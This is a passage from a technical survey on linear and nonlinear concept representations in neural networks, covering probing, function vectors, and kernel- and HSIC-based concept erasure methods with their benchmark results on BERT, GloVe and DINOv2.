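The circle's two coordinates are weighted sums of the hidden vector, so a linear probe can find them. Engels and colleagues agree that the circles are linear in this sense, since each lies in a low-dimensional linear subspace. They give evidence against the narrower claim that every concept has a single direction. A linear classifier can separate Monday from the other days using such a circle, but it would need information from outside the circle's plane to separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the rest.

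*The world inside neural networks*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, lists many other curved structures. Image models place colours on smooth surfaces arranged by hue, saturation and lightness, and a genomic model places the whole tree of life on a complex curved surface. Fel and colleagues point out that linear probes can often read such concepts even when changing them requires a nonlinear intervention. On the weekday circle, for example, the point halfway along the straight line from Monday to Thursday is (0.05, 0.22), close to the centre, where there is no weekday. Moving along a fixed direction can therefore take a vector to a place the network never uses, even though a fixed direction is enough to identify Monday.

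### A decoder that found what simpler ones missed

A function vector is a direction that makes a language model perform a task when added to the model's hidden vector. To make one for naming capitals, *Steerable but Not Decodable* averages a model's hidden vectors separately over prompts with and without worked examples, then takes the difference. Adding this difference to the hidden vector for a new prompt without examples often makes the model name the right capital. The experiments covered 12 tasks in six models, or 72 combinations.

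The paper then tests whether the hidden vectors for prompts without examples already contain the answer. It uses the "logit lens", which applies the model's final readout to an earlier layer, and counts how often the right token is among the ten highest-scoring. In ten combinations the function vector worked, but the logit lens found the answer less than 10% of the time at every layer. For capitals in Llama-3.1-8B, the function vector worked 88% of the time and the logit lens 5.6%.

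An MLP trained on the same kind of hidden vectors and tested on new inputs recovered five of the ten cases. The last column shows the MLP's selectivity, with shuffled labels as the control.

| Model and task | Logit lens | MLP | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B Instruct, first letter of a word | 8.1% | 91.2% | 57 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B Instruct, first letter of a word | 4.7% | 49.3% | 18 points |
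| Llama-3.1-8B, broader category of a word | 2.3% | 44.1% | 26 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, capital of a country | 5.6% | 39.6% | 27 points |
| Mistral-7B Instruct, capital of a country | 5.6% | 11.8% | 11 points |

On a task about the colours of objects, the MLP had the right colour among its top ten guesses 82 to 88% of the time, but it scored 88 to 99% in the control with shuffled labels. The control was necessary because there are so few colours that the MLP could succeed without using the hidden vector.

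The paper concludes that the model had encoded the five recovered answers nonlinearly. The evidence is weak, because neither of the simpler decoders was a linear probe trained on the answers. The logit lens has fixed weights, and the other decoder, a version of the "tuned lens", adjusts only the scale and offset of each coordinate before applying the same readout. Even this adjustment raised the result for first letters in Llama-3.1-8B Instruct from 4.7% to 12.8%, above the paper's 10% threshold. A linear probe trained on these tasks might have found directions that both lenses missed. For capitals in Llama-3.1-8B, the MLP did best at the second of 32 layers, so it may also have computed part of the answer itself, which is the concern raised in the capacity argument.

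The other five cases are not clear evidence of hidden information either. The decoders were run on prompts without the function vector, and the model may never have computed the answer for them. The paper interprets function vectors as instructions to carry out a computation. If so, adding one could make the model produce an answer that was not in its hidden vector before.

### Why networks often favour linear codes

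Each layer of a standard network begins by computing weighted sums of its inputs. If a concept has its own direction, the next layer can use it immediately, but a nonlinear code must be decoded first. Fel and colleagues cite a 2026 argument by Gorton that, for this reason, nonlinear features are hard to use in models that read their features linearly. They support it by proving, for a simplified case, that a linear readout cannot use a code that has no covariance with the concept.

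This argument is strong for the last hidden layer, because only a linear readout follows it. For example, the puzzle network's readout predicts "country" with more than 95% accuracy, so "country" must be linearly readable from the last hidden layer, even though it is not from the second hidden layer.

In earlier layers, the argument concerns cost, and the cost can be small. A ReLU unit outputs its weighted sum when the sum is positive and zero otherwise. Two such units compute a magnitude:

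ReLU(h) + ReLU(−h) = |h|

They are enough to read "country" from the food score. They can also read exclusive-or from h₁ + h₂, because |h₁ + h₂| is 2 when h₁ and h₂ have the same sign and 0 when their signs differ.

When dimensions are scarce, the benefit of a nonlinear code can outweigh this drawback. Shi and colleagues compare two ways of storing two independent yes-or-no features, each present with probability p, in a single coordinate. If the network stores one feature and drops the other, its total expected squared error is p. If it stores the difference z₁ − z₂, as in the earlier example, and reads each feature with a ReLU unit, it makes mistakes only when both features are present, and the error is 2p². For p = 0.05, the errors are 0.05 and 0.005, and the ReLU decoder explains about 95% of each feature's variance, while a linear decoder explains at most half.

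Shi and colleagues conclude that a low linear-probe score does not necessarily mean that a feature is absent. The result also depends heavily on the metric researchers use. In this example, the stored number is always 1 when z₁ is present alone and never 1 when z₁ is absent. As a score for z₁, it has an AUROC of 0.976, so a researcher who looked only at the AUROC would not notice anything missing.

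The answer also depends on what "linear" means. Garg and colleagues distinguish linear representation, in which a layer adds up a fixed vector for each feature, from linear accessibility, in which linear probes can recover the features. The code z₁ − z₂ is linear in the first sense, but linear probes cannot recover its features accurately. The simplified onion code is similar. Each token in each position contributes a fixed vector, but a token's vectors for different positions are parallel and differ only in length.

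The recurrent networks support the idea that networks learn codes their later steps can decode. The onion code requires a decoder that receives its own outputs as inputs. When Csordás and colleagues trained networks of the same small size without this feedback, the networks could not decode the layers this way and learned linear subspaces instead.

Training on text may also push networks towards linear codes. *Cross-Entropy Induces Linear Representations* (2026) studies interactions between features, such as the product in exclusive-or, in next-token predictors with few spare dimensions. Training preferentially keeps interactions that are both common in the data and highly useful for prediction. In the simplest setting, an interaction's priority is its frequency multiplied by its usefulness. A linear probe is therefore more likely to miss a combination that is rare or helps little with prediction.

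### Strong and weak forms of the hypothesis

Lewis Smith's 2024 essay *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* separated two claims that people often made under the same name: the strong linear representation hypothesis, that all the features a network uses have linear directions, and the weak hypothesis, that some do. Smith later wrote that he should have been more confident and used "is wrong" in the title.

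Lee and colleagues count both the onion code and the calendar circles as counterexamples to the strong form. The onion code is more relevant to what linear probes miss, because linear probes can read individual days and months from the circles. However, the onion code comes from tiny networks trained on an artificial task, while the circles arose in large language models trained on ordinary text. The puzzle network is a chosen example, and its gradient-reversal successor was trained to defeat linear classifiers. These cases disprove the claim that every feature has its own linearly readable direction, but they do not show that linear probes often miss important concepts in large language models.

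Much evidence supports the weak form of the hypothesis, that some features are linear. Lee and colleagues list studies that found linear directions for sentiment, truthfulness, political perspective, grammatical number, and the latitude and longitude of places. But no result can refute the weak form, because its defenders can always reply that a feature found not to be linear is not one of the features it covers. Evidence for one feature or model also does not necessarily apply to another. Yet many papers use the hypothesis to justify linear methods in general. Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers that used the term in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025.

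They propose a version that an experiment can refute. The researcher specifies a model, a layer, a feature, a set of inputs, a loss and a tolerance ε. The feature is linearly represented there if some weights W and constant b satisfy

average loss of (Wh + b) ≤ ε

By this standard, the puzzle network's second hidden layer represents "food" linearly but does not represent "country" linearly. Its last hidden layer represents both linearly. Lee and colleagues treat the network's use of the representation as a separate claim.

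Lee and colleagues describe a study by Merullo and colleagues of when two language models, GPT-J and OLMo 7B, encode relations between names linearly. A linear map could turn the hidden vector of one name into that of the other for pairs that often occur together in the training data, such as countries and their capitals, but not for pairs that rarely do, such as companies and their chief executives. This fits the idea that training favours common combinations, but the link between frequency and linearity may not be causal.

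How linearity varies with depth is harder to explain. Mathematical arguments for linear codes mostly concern the last layer, where the readout is linear, but experiments usually find the clearest linear codes in the middle layers. Several of the nonlinear codes in the survey, including spirals for numbers, come from the last layer. One possible reason is that the linear readout uses only what helps predict the next token, so training does little to keep other concepts linear. Lee and colleagues regard the question as open. Barez and colleagues describe the hypothesis as a useful approximation in some settings rather than a universal law.

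## Can a nonlinear classifier recover what a linear adversary cannot?

A nonlinear classifier can often recover a concept that a linear adversary cannot. For example, a small MLP could still predict gender from GloVe word vectors after R-LACE had hidden it from linear classifiers. Researchers have since built erasure methods meant to stop nonlinear adversaries too. The early ones applied the same linear adversarial game to nonlinear features.

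### What a kernel does

A kernel is a function that takes two vectors and returns a number for how similar they are. The useful property of most kernels is that this number equals an ordinary dot product between two longer lists of features, one computed from each vector. In the plane, for example, the kernel (x·y + 1)² is the dot product of two lists of the form

(1, √2h₁, √2h₂, h₁², √2h₁h₂, h₂²)

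A linear classifier on these six features can put weight on the product h₁h₂, so it solves exclusive-or. It never has to compute the features, because its score is also a weighted sum of similarities to the N training examples:

score(h) = β₁κ(x₁, h) + … + β_Nκ(x_N, h) + b

With six features this saves little. But a cubic kernel on 300-dimensional word vectors has about 4.6 million features, and the Gaussian (RBF) kernel, exp(−γ‖x − y‖²), has infinitely many. The number γ sets how fast similarity falls with distance, and a larger γ allows finer boundaries between classes.

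### The linear game on kernel features

The linear game depends on the representations only through dot products, so Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022), in *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, replaced each dot product with a kernel. The projection removes one direction from the kernel's feature space, and the adversary is linear in those features and therefore nonlinear in the original vector. Playing this game exactly takes time proportional to N⁴, so they approximated the kernel with 1,024 features per word and ran the R-LACE procedure on those.

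This produces altered feature lists, but anyone using the word vectors still needs them to have 300 coordinates. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore trained an MLP to map each original vector to a new one whose kernel features match the projected ones as closely as possible.

They tested the method on the 15,000 gender-biased GloVe words from the R-LACE experiment. Before erasure, classifiers with every kernel predicted gender with more than 99% accuracy. After erasure and the mapping back to 300 coordinates, they trained new support vector machines with various kernels and an MLP with one hidden layer of 128 units. The table gives their accuracy on gender, in percent. The two mixes are weighted sums of the other kernels, one with learned weights and the other with equal weights.

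| Kernel used to erase | Same kernel, same settings | Polynomial | RBF | Laplace | Linear | Sigmoid | Learned mix | Equal mix | MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial | 59 | 98 | 96 | 93 | 55 | 49 | 98 | 49 | 97 |
| RBF | 69 | 98 | 96 | 93 | 59 | 49 | 98 | 49 | 97 |
| Laplace | 75 | 98 | 96 | 94 | 61 | 49 | 98 | 59 | 97 |
| Linear | 54 | 98 | 96 | 93 | 54 | 49 | 98 | 49 | 97 |
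| Sigmoid | 49 | 98 | 93 | 89 | 65 | 49 | 97 | 64 | 97 |
| Learned mix | 69 | 98 | 96 | 94 | 57 | 49 | 98 | 49 | 97 |
| Equal mix | 49 | 98 | 96 | 94 | 58 | 49 | 98 | 49 | 97 |

An adversary with the same kernel and settings as the eraser falls to between 49 and 75% accuracy. A polynomial adversary reaches 98% even against polynomial erasure if its settings differ from the eraser's. An MLP adversary reaches 97% whichever kernel the eraser uses.

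The apparent success in the sigmoid column is probably just the result of a second linear test. With the settings used, the sigmoid kernel is tanh(0.01 x·y), which for vectors of length 1 is almost exactly 0.01 times the linear kernel. The small factor works like a heavier penalty on the weights, which would explain why this adversary does even worse than the linear one.

The averages in the "same kernel" column also combine widely varying scores. For RBF kernels, the matching adversary scored 49% at γ = 0.1, 68% at 0.15 and 89% at 0.2, and for one cubic kernel it scored 93%.

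The erasure did little harm to other information. The correlation between word-vector distances and human similarity judgements fell from 0.400 to between 0.387 and 0.396, depending on the kernel. On BERT's vectors for the biographies, accuracy on professions fell from 76.9% to 74.2%. Scores on a standard test of gender bias, which compares how close men's and women's names lie to words for science and art, improved by about half with every kernel, including the linear one. The test relies on average similarities, so its scores can improve while an MLP can still predict gender almost perfectly.

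### Why protection against one kernel does not carry over

The earlier one-dimensional example, with class A at 0 and class B at −1 or +1, shows the basic weakness of erasing a concept from kernel features. Let the kernel features be h and h². The class means are (0, 0) and (0, 1), so the game removes the second feature and leaves (h, 0). No linear classifier on these features can now tell the classes apart, but squaring h again separates them perfectly. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* makes the same objection in general, that this kind of erasure stops adversaries that are linear in one feature space but leaves the concept open to any that are nonlinear in that space.

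Ravfogel and colleagues argue that the transfer fails because each kernel, and each setting of a kernel, defines different features. This explains some of the results in the table. For instance, equalising the class averages of all quadratic features does not constrain cubic ones.

It does not account for the cubic kernels. All cubic kernels with a positive constant term have the same features on the same vectors, the products of up to three coordinates, and the settings change only the relative scale of those features. Because rescaling is an invertible linear change, the equal-means theorem implies that erasure that worked for one cubic kernel should work for all of them. Yet a cubic kernel with other settings recovered gender 98% of the time, even where the matching adversary had scored 49%. The leak probably comes from a step outside the adversarial game, either the approximation, which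 keeps 1,024 of 4.6 million features, or the network that maps the features back to a word vector.

The mapping can leave traces even when its training succeeds. In the one-dimensional example, the eraser wants a number h′ whose features are (h, 0), and no such number exists unless h is 0. The training loss has one term for the mismatch with the projected features and another for whatever remains of the removed feature:

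(h′ − h)² + h′⁴ + h′⁴

For h = 1, the minimum is at h′ = 0.5. Class B therefore moves to −0.5 and +0.5 while class A stays at 0. The squared value still separates the two classes without error, so the kernel that the eraser was designed to block still recovers the concept.

Something similar seems to have happened with the word vectors. Before the mapping, a linear classifier scored 50.59% on the projected features, while always guessing the more common label would score 50.58%. The mapping network then reproduced those features with an average error of 1.8%, yet the matching adversary scored as high as 93% on its output. The network also starts from the original vector and adds a correction to it, so any gender information that the 1,024 features don't capture can remain in the output. How much each step contributed is unclear, because the later adversaries used the exact kernel while the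 eraser had used the approximation.

### From equal means to equal distributions

A stronger aim is to give the altered vectors the same distribution in every class, so that they are statistically independent of the concept. No classifier can beat that. Take any rule g that guesses a label from the altered vector h. Its accuracy is

Σ P(c) × P(g(h) = c | class c) = Σ P(c) × P(g(h) = c)

The two sides are equal because independence means the rule makes each guess equally often whatever the true class. The right-hand side is a weighted average of the class frequencies P(c), so it cannot exceed the largest of them, which is the accuracy of always guessing the most common class. The argument holds for any classifier, linear or nonlinear, even with unlimited data and computation.

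Kernels can measure how far a set of vectors is from this ideal. The Gaussian kernel is "characteristic", meaning two distributions have the same average feature list only if they are identical. The distance between the two averages is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). In the example with class A at 0 and class B at −1 or +1, the ordinary means are equal, but a Gaussian kernel with γ = 1 gives a squared MMD of 0.77.

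The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) extends this to any pair of variables. It adds up the squared covariances between the kernel features of one variable and those of the other, and with characteristic kernels it is zero exactly when the variables are independent. For a two-valued concept that a fraction p of the inputs have, with one indicator per label as the label's features, HSIC is just a rescaled MMD:

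HSIC = 2p²(1 − p)² × MMD²

Researchers estimate the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) from n examples as trace(KHLH)/n². The matrix K contains the similarities between all pairs of vectors, L contains the similarities between all pairs of labels, and H subtracts the averages.

### Erasers that aim for independence

*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) introduces LEOPARD, which keeps the orthogonal projection of the linear methods but trains it to minimise the MMD between classes, using a sum of five Gaussian kernels. LEOPARD removes far more directions than R-LACE, keeping 150 or even 50 of BERT's 768 dimensions. It works better when LEACE first removes the difference in means, because training on the MMD alone tends to leave part of a strong linear signal in place.

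Using a projection to remove a concept with a curved encoding can also remove other information. In the earlier example of two circles, projecting onto any line leaves values up to 1 for the inner class and up to 2 for the outer one, so their distributions still differ. To hide the class, a projection has to delete the whole plane, including each point's angle. A nonlinear eraser could divide every vector by its length, which would hide the class completely and keep the angle.

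Obliviator is a nonlinear method that trains a small MLP to lower the HSIC between its output and the concept, while keeping the HSIC between its output and the original vectors high. If labels for the main task are available, it also preserves dependence on them. A second step chooses functions of the output that covary strongly with the information to be kept and have zero covariance with the concept. These become the input to the next MLP, and the two steps repeat. Obliviator computes the kernel features from the altered vector, so it does not have to map them back to a vector, and training penalizes concept information that an adversary could still recover by computing a feature such as h².

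The last traces of a concept take the longest to remove. On BERT's vectors for the biographies, Obliviator took 22 seconds to lower the accuracy of gender prediction from 99.4% to 70%, but 324 seconds to lower it from 60% to the majority rate.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) uses a conditional autoencoder. An encoder compresses the representation into a code of 512 numbers, and a decoder rebuilds the representation from the code and the concept label. The training loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a multiple of the HSIC between code and concept. Because the decoder already receives the label, encoding it in the code as well would do little to improve reconstruction. After training, the code serves as the erased representation. The method needs no labels for the main task.

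### Leakage and cost

All three methods have been tested on BERT's vectors for the biographies. Before erasure, nonlinear classifiers predict gender with 99.4% accuracy and profession with about 80%. The majority baseline for gender is about 54%.

| Eraser | Gender accuracy after erasure | Profession accuracy after erasure |
|---|---|---|
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 54.1% |
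| Obliviator, without profession labels | about 56% | about 56% |
| Obliviator, with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% |
| Conditional autoencoder | about 56% | about 74% |

The rows are not strictly comparable. The adversaries for LEOPARD were MLPs from a standard software library, with accuracy averaged over five runs. For the last three rows, Simai and colleagues used an MLP with five hidden layers and reported the most accurate of three training runs. They also trained each eraser with five random seeds and reported the seed with the best trade-off, which makes the results look somewhat better than an average over seeds would. The Obliviator figures come from the developers of a competing method.

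In its own paper, Obliviator reduced classifiers' accuracy at recovering the erased concept to near the majority rate on biographies and two sets of Twitter messages, while the best earlier methods left it 8 to 14 points above that rate. How much erasure lowered accuracy on the main task also depended on the model. When the method used profession labels and vectors from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter language model, fully erasing gender lowered profession accuracy only slightly. The paper interprets this as a sign that the trade-off reflects how a given model entangles two concepts, and not necessarily a link between them in the world.

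LEOPARD did well on word vectors. It kept 125 of 300 dimensions and lowered the accuracy of gender prediction from 100% to 51.8%, where guessing would give 50%. The vectors' correlation with human similarity judgements fell from 0.70 to 0.64. LEOPARD did worse on Twitter messages, with dialect as a stand-in for race. It kept only 15 of 300 dimensions, yet race accuracy was still 57.2%, against a baseline of 50%, and sentiment accuracy fell from 75.8% to 70.2%. With two earlier nonlinear erasers, FaRM and KRaM, race accuracy was 53.7% and sentiment accuracy was 73.9%. Saillenfest and Lemberger attribute the gap to the limits of linear projections.

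In a further test, Simai and colleagues varied the type of adversary. The nearest-neighbour classifier gives each vector the most common label among the training vectors closest to it. Each column heading gives the majority baseline.

| Adversary | Gender, biographies (53.7%) | Race, tweets labelled for mentions (50.1%) | Race, tweets labelled for sentiment (63.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP with four layers | 55.6% | 52.9% | 64.1% |
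| Support vector machine, RBF kernel | 54.3% | 56.0% | 63.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 56.8% | 57.3% | 62.4% |

Most of these figures are within about three points of the baseline. But in the middle column, the MLP's excess over the baseline is less than half that of the nearest-neighbour classifier. No adversary is the strongest in every case. An evaluation with MLPs alone would have made the erasure of race look nearly complete.

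### What the 2026 guarantee assumes

Simai and colleagues also prove that their autoencoder's code Z holds as much information about the representation X as any code independent of the concept C can, if Z is independent of C and the decoder rebuilds X perfectly from Z and C. They assume that X is a function of C and everything else, U, that U is independent of C, and that different pairs (U, C) give different representations.

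The proof is short. Z is computed from X and independent of C, so

I(X; Z) = H(X | C) − H(X | Z, C)

where H(X | C) is the uncertainty about X that remains once C is known. The encoder cannot change this first term. Perfect reconstruction makes the second term zero, which is its minimum, so I(X; Z) is as large as it can be. If U is independent of C, the result equals H(U), the information in everything else.

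In the two-circle example, C is the circle a point lies on and U is the point's angle. As long as both circles have the same distribution of angles, U is a perfect code, because it contains no information about C, and U and C together determine the point.

The theorem assumes that Z is independent of C, which already means that no classifier can predict C from Z better than chance. It therefore doesn't establish protection from adversaries, but it does show that a code with this protection need not lose anything else. Simai and colleagues say that training on finite data may not meet the theorem's conditions. They also prove that, under a regularity condition, a small reconstruction error limits how much of U is lost, but they have no matching bound on what an adversary can recover from a code that is only nearly independent of C.

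The assumption about U fails in the main benchmark. Women are more common in some professions than in others, so a biography's profession is evidence of gender, and a code that is independent of gender has to lose some information about profession. Simai and colleagues studied such violations in a simulation with three hidden variables and a four-valued concept related to one of them. An MLP predicted the concept no better than chance, however strong the relationship was. The code kept the two unrelated variables almost intact and gradually lost the third as the relationship grew stronger. When the concept is the third variable's quartile, a code independent of the concept can keep the variable's position within its quartile but not which quartile it is in.

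With real data, erasing one concept can greatly reduce accuracy on another. The Obliviator experiments varied how closely race and sentiment were linked in a set of tweets, and measured sentiment accuracy once race accuracy was down to 55%. Sentiment accuracy fell from 75.4% to 74.5% when there was no link, and from 72.4% to 57.8% when 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African-American English.

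### Why failed adversaries do not prove independence

A successful adversary proves that information remains in the representation, but a failed one proves only that this classifier, trained in this way on this sample, did not recover any. Under the bound that Pimentel and colleagues use, each adversary gives a lower limit on the information in a representation, so testing more adversaries cannot establish an upper limit.

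In the clearest case of failure through poor training in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, MLPs scored at chance on vectors from which a support vector machine with a narrow RBF kernel recovered gender about 80% of the time. Similarly, in the kernel experiment on GloVe, the equal mix of kernels mostly scored 49% on vectors from which the polynomial kernel recovered gender 98% of the time. Adding kernels combines their features, so the mix included the polynomial features and probably failed because of its settings.

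The paper on Obliviator also reports a stricter check, which tests whether an MLP with five hidden layers can fit even its own training examples. As erasure progressed, the MLP's training accuracy fell almost to the majority rate, which suggests that the classes overlap. The classifier must be only moderately flexible, since a flexible enough one can fit almost any finite set of points. An MLP that trains badly would also have low accuracy, even if the classes didn't overlap.

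A change of coordinates can be enough to restore an adversary's accuracy. Simai and colleagues took hidden representations of toxic and non-toxic prompts from the language model Qwen2.5-7B and applied MiMiC, an affine map that matches the means and covariances of two classes. New probes then predicted toxicity with 71.3% accuracy. After they applied the map's exact inverse, new probes reached 84.9%, close to the 86.8% for unaltered representations. An invertible map neither adds nor removes information, so the first set of probes had missed much of the information about toxicity that remained in the mapped representations.

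Accuracy is also a coarse measure when one label is more common. Suppose 37% of tweets are in one dialect, and a code splits the tweets into two equal halves, with 49% of the first half and 25% of the second in that dialect. The best guess is the other dialect in both halves, so accuracy stays at the majority rate of 63%. Yet a tweet in the first half is almost twice as likely to be in the rarer dialect as one in the second, and a score based on the halves has an AUROC of 0.63.

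Testing directly for independence doesn't require choosing a classifier. Simai and colleagues computed the HSIC between code and race on new tweets, then shuffled the labels 500 times to see what values arise by chance. They repeated this on 20 separate samples of each size. The table shows how many samples led the test to reject independence at the 5% level. If code and race were independent, about one in 20 would do so by chance.

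| Representation | 1,000 tweets | 2,000 tweets | 5,000 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered BERT, both sets | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Erased, tweets labelled for mentions | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Erased, tweets labelled for sentiment | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

The codes look independent of race with 1,000 tweets per sample but mostly do not with 5,000, so some dependence remains and the theorem's condition does not hold for these codes. The dependence is weak, since HSIC fell by a factor of at least 67 on both sets.

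Even this test can miss a concept that is perfectly recoverable. One example extends exclusive-or from two coordinates to fifty. Each coordinate is +1 or −1 at random, and the label is their product. Any 49 of the coordinates are independent of the label, but multiplying all fifty gives it without error. For a Gaussian kernel of any width, the squared MMD between the two classes is at most 4/2⁵⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵. With 10,000 vectors, the sampling error in the estimate is on the order of 10⁻⁴. HSIC is above zero here, as the theory requires, but too small to detect with any realistic amount of data.

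## Can later layers of the network use what the linear adversary missed?

A separately trained MLP can often recover a concept from vectors in which linear classifiers cannot detect it. Whether the concept still affects the network's behaviour depends on whether the network's later layers can recover it too. Users of linear erasure have often argued that they cannot, because the last layer is linear. *Null It Out* made this argument for gender, and Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023), in *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, made it for models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. For this reason, they "discount any non-linearly encoded information".

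Their own results give some reason to doubt this. In their test sentences, the right answer depends on how two noun phrases are related (poodles are dogs) and whether the rest of the sentence preserves or reverses the inference. "Some poodles bark" implies "some dogs bark", but "no dogs bark" implies "no poodles bark". Rozanova and colleagues used INLP to remove these two features from the vector that enters the model's classification head, and accuracy mostly stayed the same. They then removed the right answer itself. In one version of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, the accuracy of linear probes for the answer fell from 78.1% to 40.6%. Given the same edited vectors, the head was still right 78.2% of the time, compared with 79.8% before.

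Rozanova and colleagues suspect that INLP removed too few dimensions from highly redundant vectors. But a redundant linear signal would have helped the probes as well. If the head were a linear classifier, a well-trained probe should have come close to its 78% accuracy on these vectors. Perhaps the probes trained badly, or perhaps the head can use information that a linear probe can't. The standard RoBERTa head has two linear layers with a nonlinear function between them. Even a single linear layer that chooses among several answers can reveal more than a linear probe does.

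### When only one linear layer follows

Ravfogel and colleagues examined the argument mathematically in their 2022 work on log-linear guardedness. Two of them had relied on it in earlier papers. A log-linear classifier is a linear classifier that uses a fixed formula to turn its scores into probabilities. A concept is log-linearly guarded when no such classifier predicts it appreciably better than a constant guess. The researchers asked whether the answers of a second linear classifier, trained on the same vectors for another task, can still reveal the concept.

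For yes-or-no answers, they prove that it cannot if the concept has two values and is guarded against the two-level classifiers described earlier. Those classifiers output one of two fixed probabilities, depending on which side of a threshold the input falls. A yes-or-no answer shows only which side of a flat surface the vector lies on, so guessing the concept from the answer amounts to using a two-level classifier with that same surface. By assumption, no such classifier does appreciably better than a constant guess.

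The assumption about two-level classifiers is essential. It fails in the one-dimensional example where class A is at 0 and class B is at −1 or +1. There, the output of a layer that outputs "yes" for values above 0.5 provides 0.31 of the 1 bit needed to identify the class.

Ravfogel and colleagues also prove a bound in terms of accuracy. Suppose a concept's two values are equally common and no linear classifier predicts the concept with more than 52% accuracy. The layer's yes-or-no answer is one such prediction, and its accuracy is 50% plus half the difference between the two groups' rates of "yes". Those rates can therefore differ by at most four percentage points.

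With more than two answers, the protection can fail completely. Take the exclusive-or arrangement, where the concept is whether the signs of a vector's two coordinates match. Let the last layer have four answers, with weights α(1, 1), α(−1, 1), α(−1, −1) and α(1, −1), so that each points at one of the four corners. The softmax function, which is standard for several answers, raises e to the power of each score and divides by the sum of the results. For α = 1 this gives:

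| Vector | Signs | Four scores | Four probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | match | 2, 0, −2, 0 | 0.776, 0.105, 0.014, 0.105 |
| (−1, −1) | match | −2, 0, 2, 0 | 0.014, 0.105, 0.776, 0.105 |
| (−1, 1) | differ | 0, 2, 0, −2 | 0.105, 0.776, 0.105, 0.014 |
| (1, −1) | differ | 0, −2, 0, 2 | 0.105, 0.014, 0.105, 0.776 |

The scores are weighted sums of a guarded vector, so they average zero in both classes and don't help a linear classifier. The probabilities have different averages in the two classes. The first averages 0.395 when the signs match and 0.105 when they differ. The top answer is enough to identify the concept, since it is the first or third when the signs match and one of the others when they differ. If the coordinates represent whether a sentence's subject and verb are singular or plural, a layer that outputs the combination, such as "plural subject, singular verb", reveals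 whether the sentence is grammatical. Ravfogel and colleagues extend the construction to any set of regions with flat boundaries, as long as all vectors in a region share one label.

*LEACE* acknowledges this leak in a footnote and notes that a classifier stacked on softmax probabilities is not a linear set-up. That is true, but the defence still fails, because a language model's last layer selects among tens of thousands of tokens, and its output can depend on a concept that no linear probe finds in the last hidden vector.

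Ravfogel and colleagues tested whether gender still leaked from BERT's vectors for the biographies after R-LACE had removed it. They trained two linear classifiers in sequence. The first sorted each biography into one of K categories with no preset meaning, and the second guessed gender from the category alone. With four to eight categories, the pair recovered gender almost perfectly. The pair is in effect a small MLP with K hidden units, trained to find gender. The result therefore shows that a linear layer with a few output categories can reveal gender, but not that a layer trained for an ordinary task will. In a separate test with 15 pairs of professions, classifiers trained to distinguish the two professions revealed much less about gender than two-category classifiers trained to reveal it.

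### When more layers follow

The defence doesn't apply in the middle of a network, because nonlinear layers come afterwards. Fel and colleagues tested this in DINOv2, an image model from Meta, with pictures of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. The task was to tell landbirds from waterbirds, and the concept to erase was the background. In the training pictures every waterbird was on water and every landbird on land, but the test set showed each of its 256 birds on both backgrounds. They applied LEACE at layer 9 and let training change all of the network's weights. They then tried to detect the background in several ways, each of which kept less of the original probe.

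| Test | What may differ from the original probe | Result for the background |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction | nothing | AUROC 0.44 |
| Refitted linear probe | direction | AUROC 0.59 |
| Nonlinear probe | direction and type of probe | AUROC above 0.98 |
| Another layer | direction, type of probe and layer | linear probes recover within two layers |

The order of the tests helps to locate the information. If the old direction fails but a refitted linear probe succeeds, the concept is still linearly readable, but in a different direction. If every linear probe fails at a layer and a nonlinear one succeeds, as happened here, the layer encodes the concept nonlinearly. If all probes fail at a layer but one succeeds at a later layer, either the nonlinear probe failed to detect the concept at the earlier layer or the information reached the later layer by another route, since later layers cannot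 create information about the input. Fel and colleagues add a fifth test, in which a separate model examines the input or the output, but success on this test is not evidence of what the original network represents.

The refitted linear probe's 0.59 may be a trace left by fitting the eraser on a finite sample. LEACE gave a different result on DINOv2's final representation, where the nonlinear probe failed too. Equalising the means therefore does not always leave a nonlinear code behind.

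### How a ReLU layer restores the concept

At layer 9, LEACE had made the means equal for the two backgrounds but not the covariances, so the two clouds of vectors still spread out in different directions. Fel and colleagues explain both where such a difference comes from and how a later layer can use it. The explanation starts from an identity for a single ReLU unit that receives the sum of two features:

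ReLU(a + b) = ½ [a + b + max(|a|, |b|) + ab / max(|a|, |b|)]

Let b be the concept, and let a be another feature that is independent of b and positive as often as negative. The unit's output contains b itself, which a linear eraser removes. It also contains a multiple of the product ab, which has no covariance with b, so a linear eraser need not remove it.

For example, suppose a is 2 or −2 and b is 1 or −1, with all four combinations equally likely, and a layer's vector consists of a, b and the unit's output.

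| a | b | Vector before erasure | Vector after LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | (2, 1, 3) | (2, 0, 2.5) |
| 2 | −1 | (2, −1, 1) | (2, 0, 1.5) |
| −2 | 1 | (−2, 1, 0) | (−2, 0, −0.5) |
| −2 | −1 | (−2, −1, 0) | (−2, 0, 0.5) |

The covariance between the vector and b is (0, 1, 0.5), so LEACE subtracts b times (0, 1, 0.5) from the vector. Afterwards the mean is (0, 0, 1) for both values of b, and no linear probe can tell the two values apart. But the third coordinate is now 1 + a/2 + ab/4, which still contains the product ab. The covariance between the first and third coordinates is 3 when b is 1 and 1 when b is −1, which is the difference in spread that Fel and colleagues saw in DINOv2.

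A later layer also receives a, so it can undo the multiplication. It first computes v, the third coordinate minus 1 minus a/2, which equals ab/4. Then

|a/4 + v| − |a/4 − v| = b

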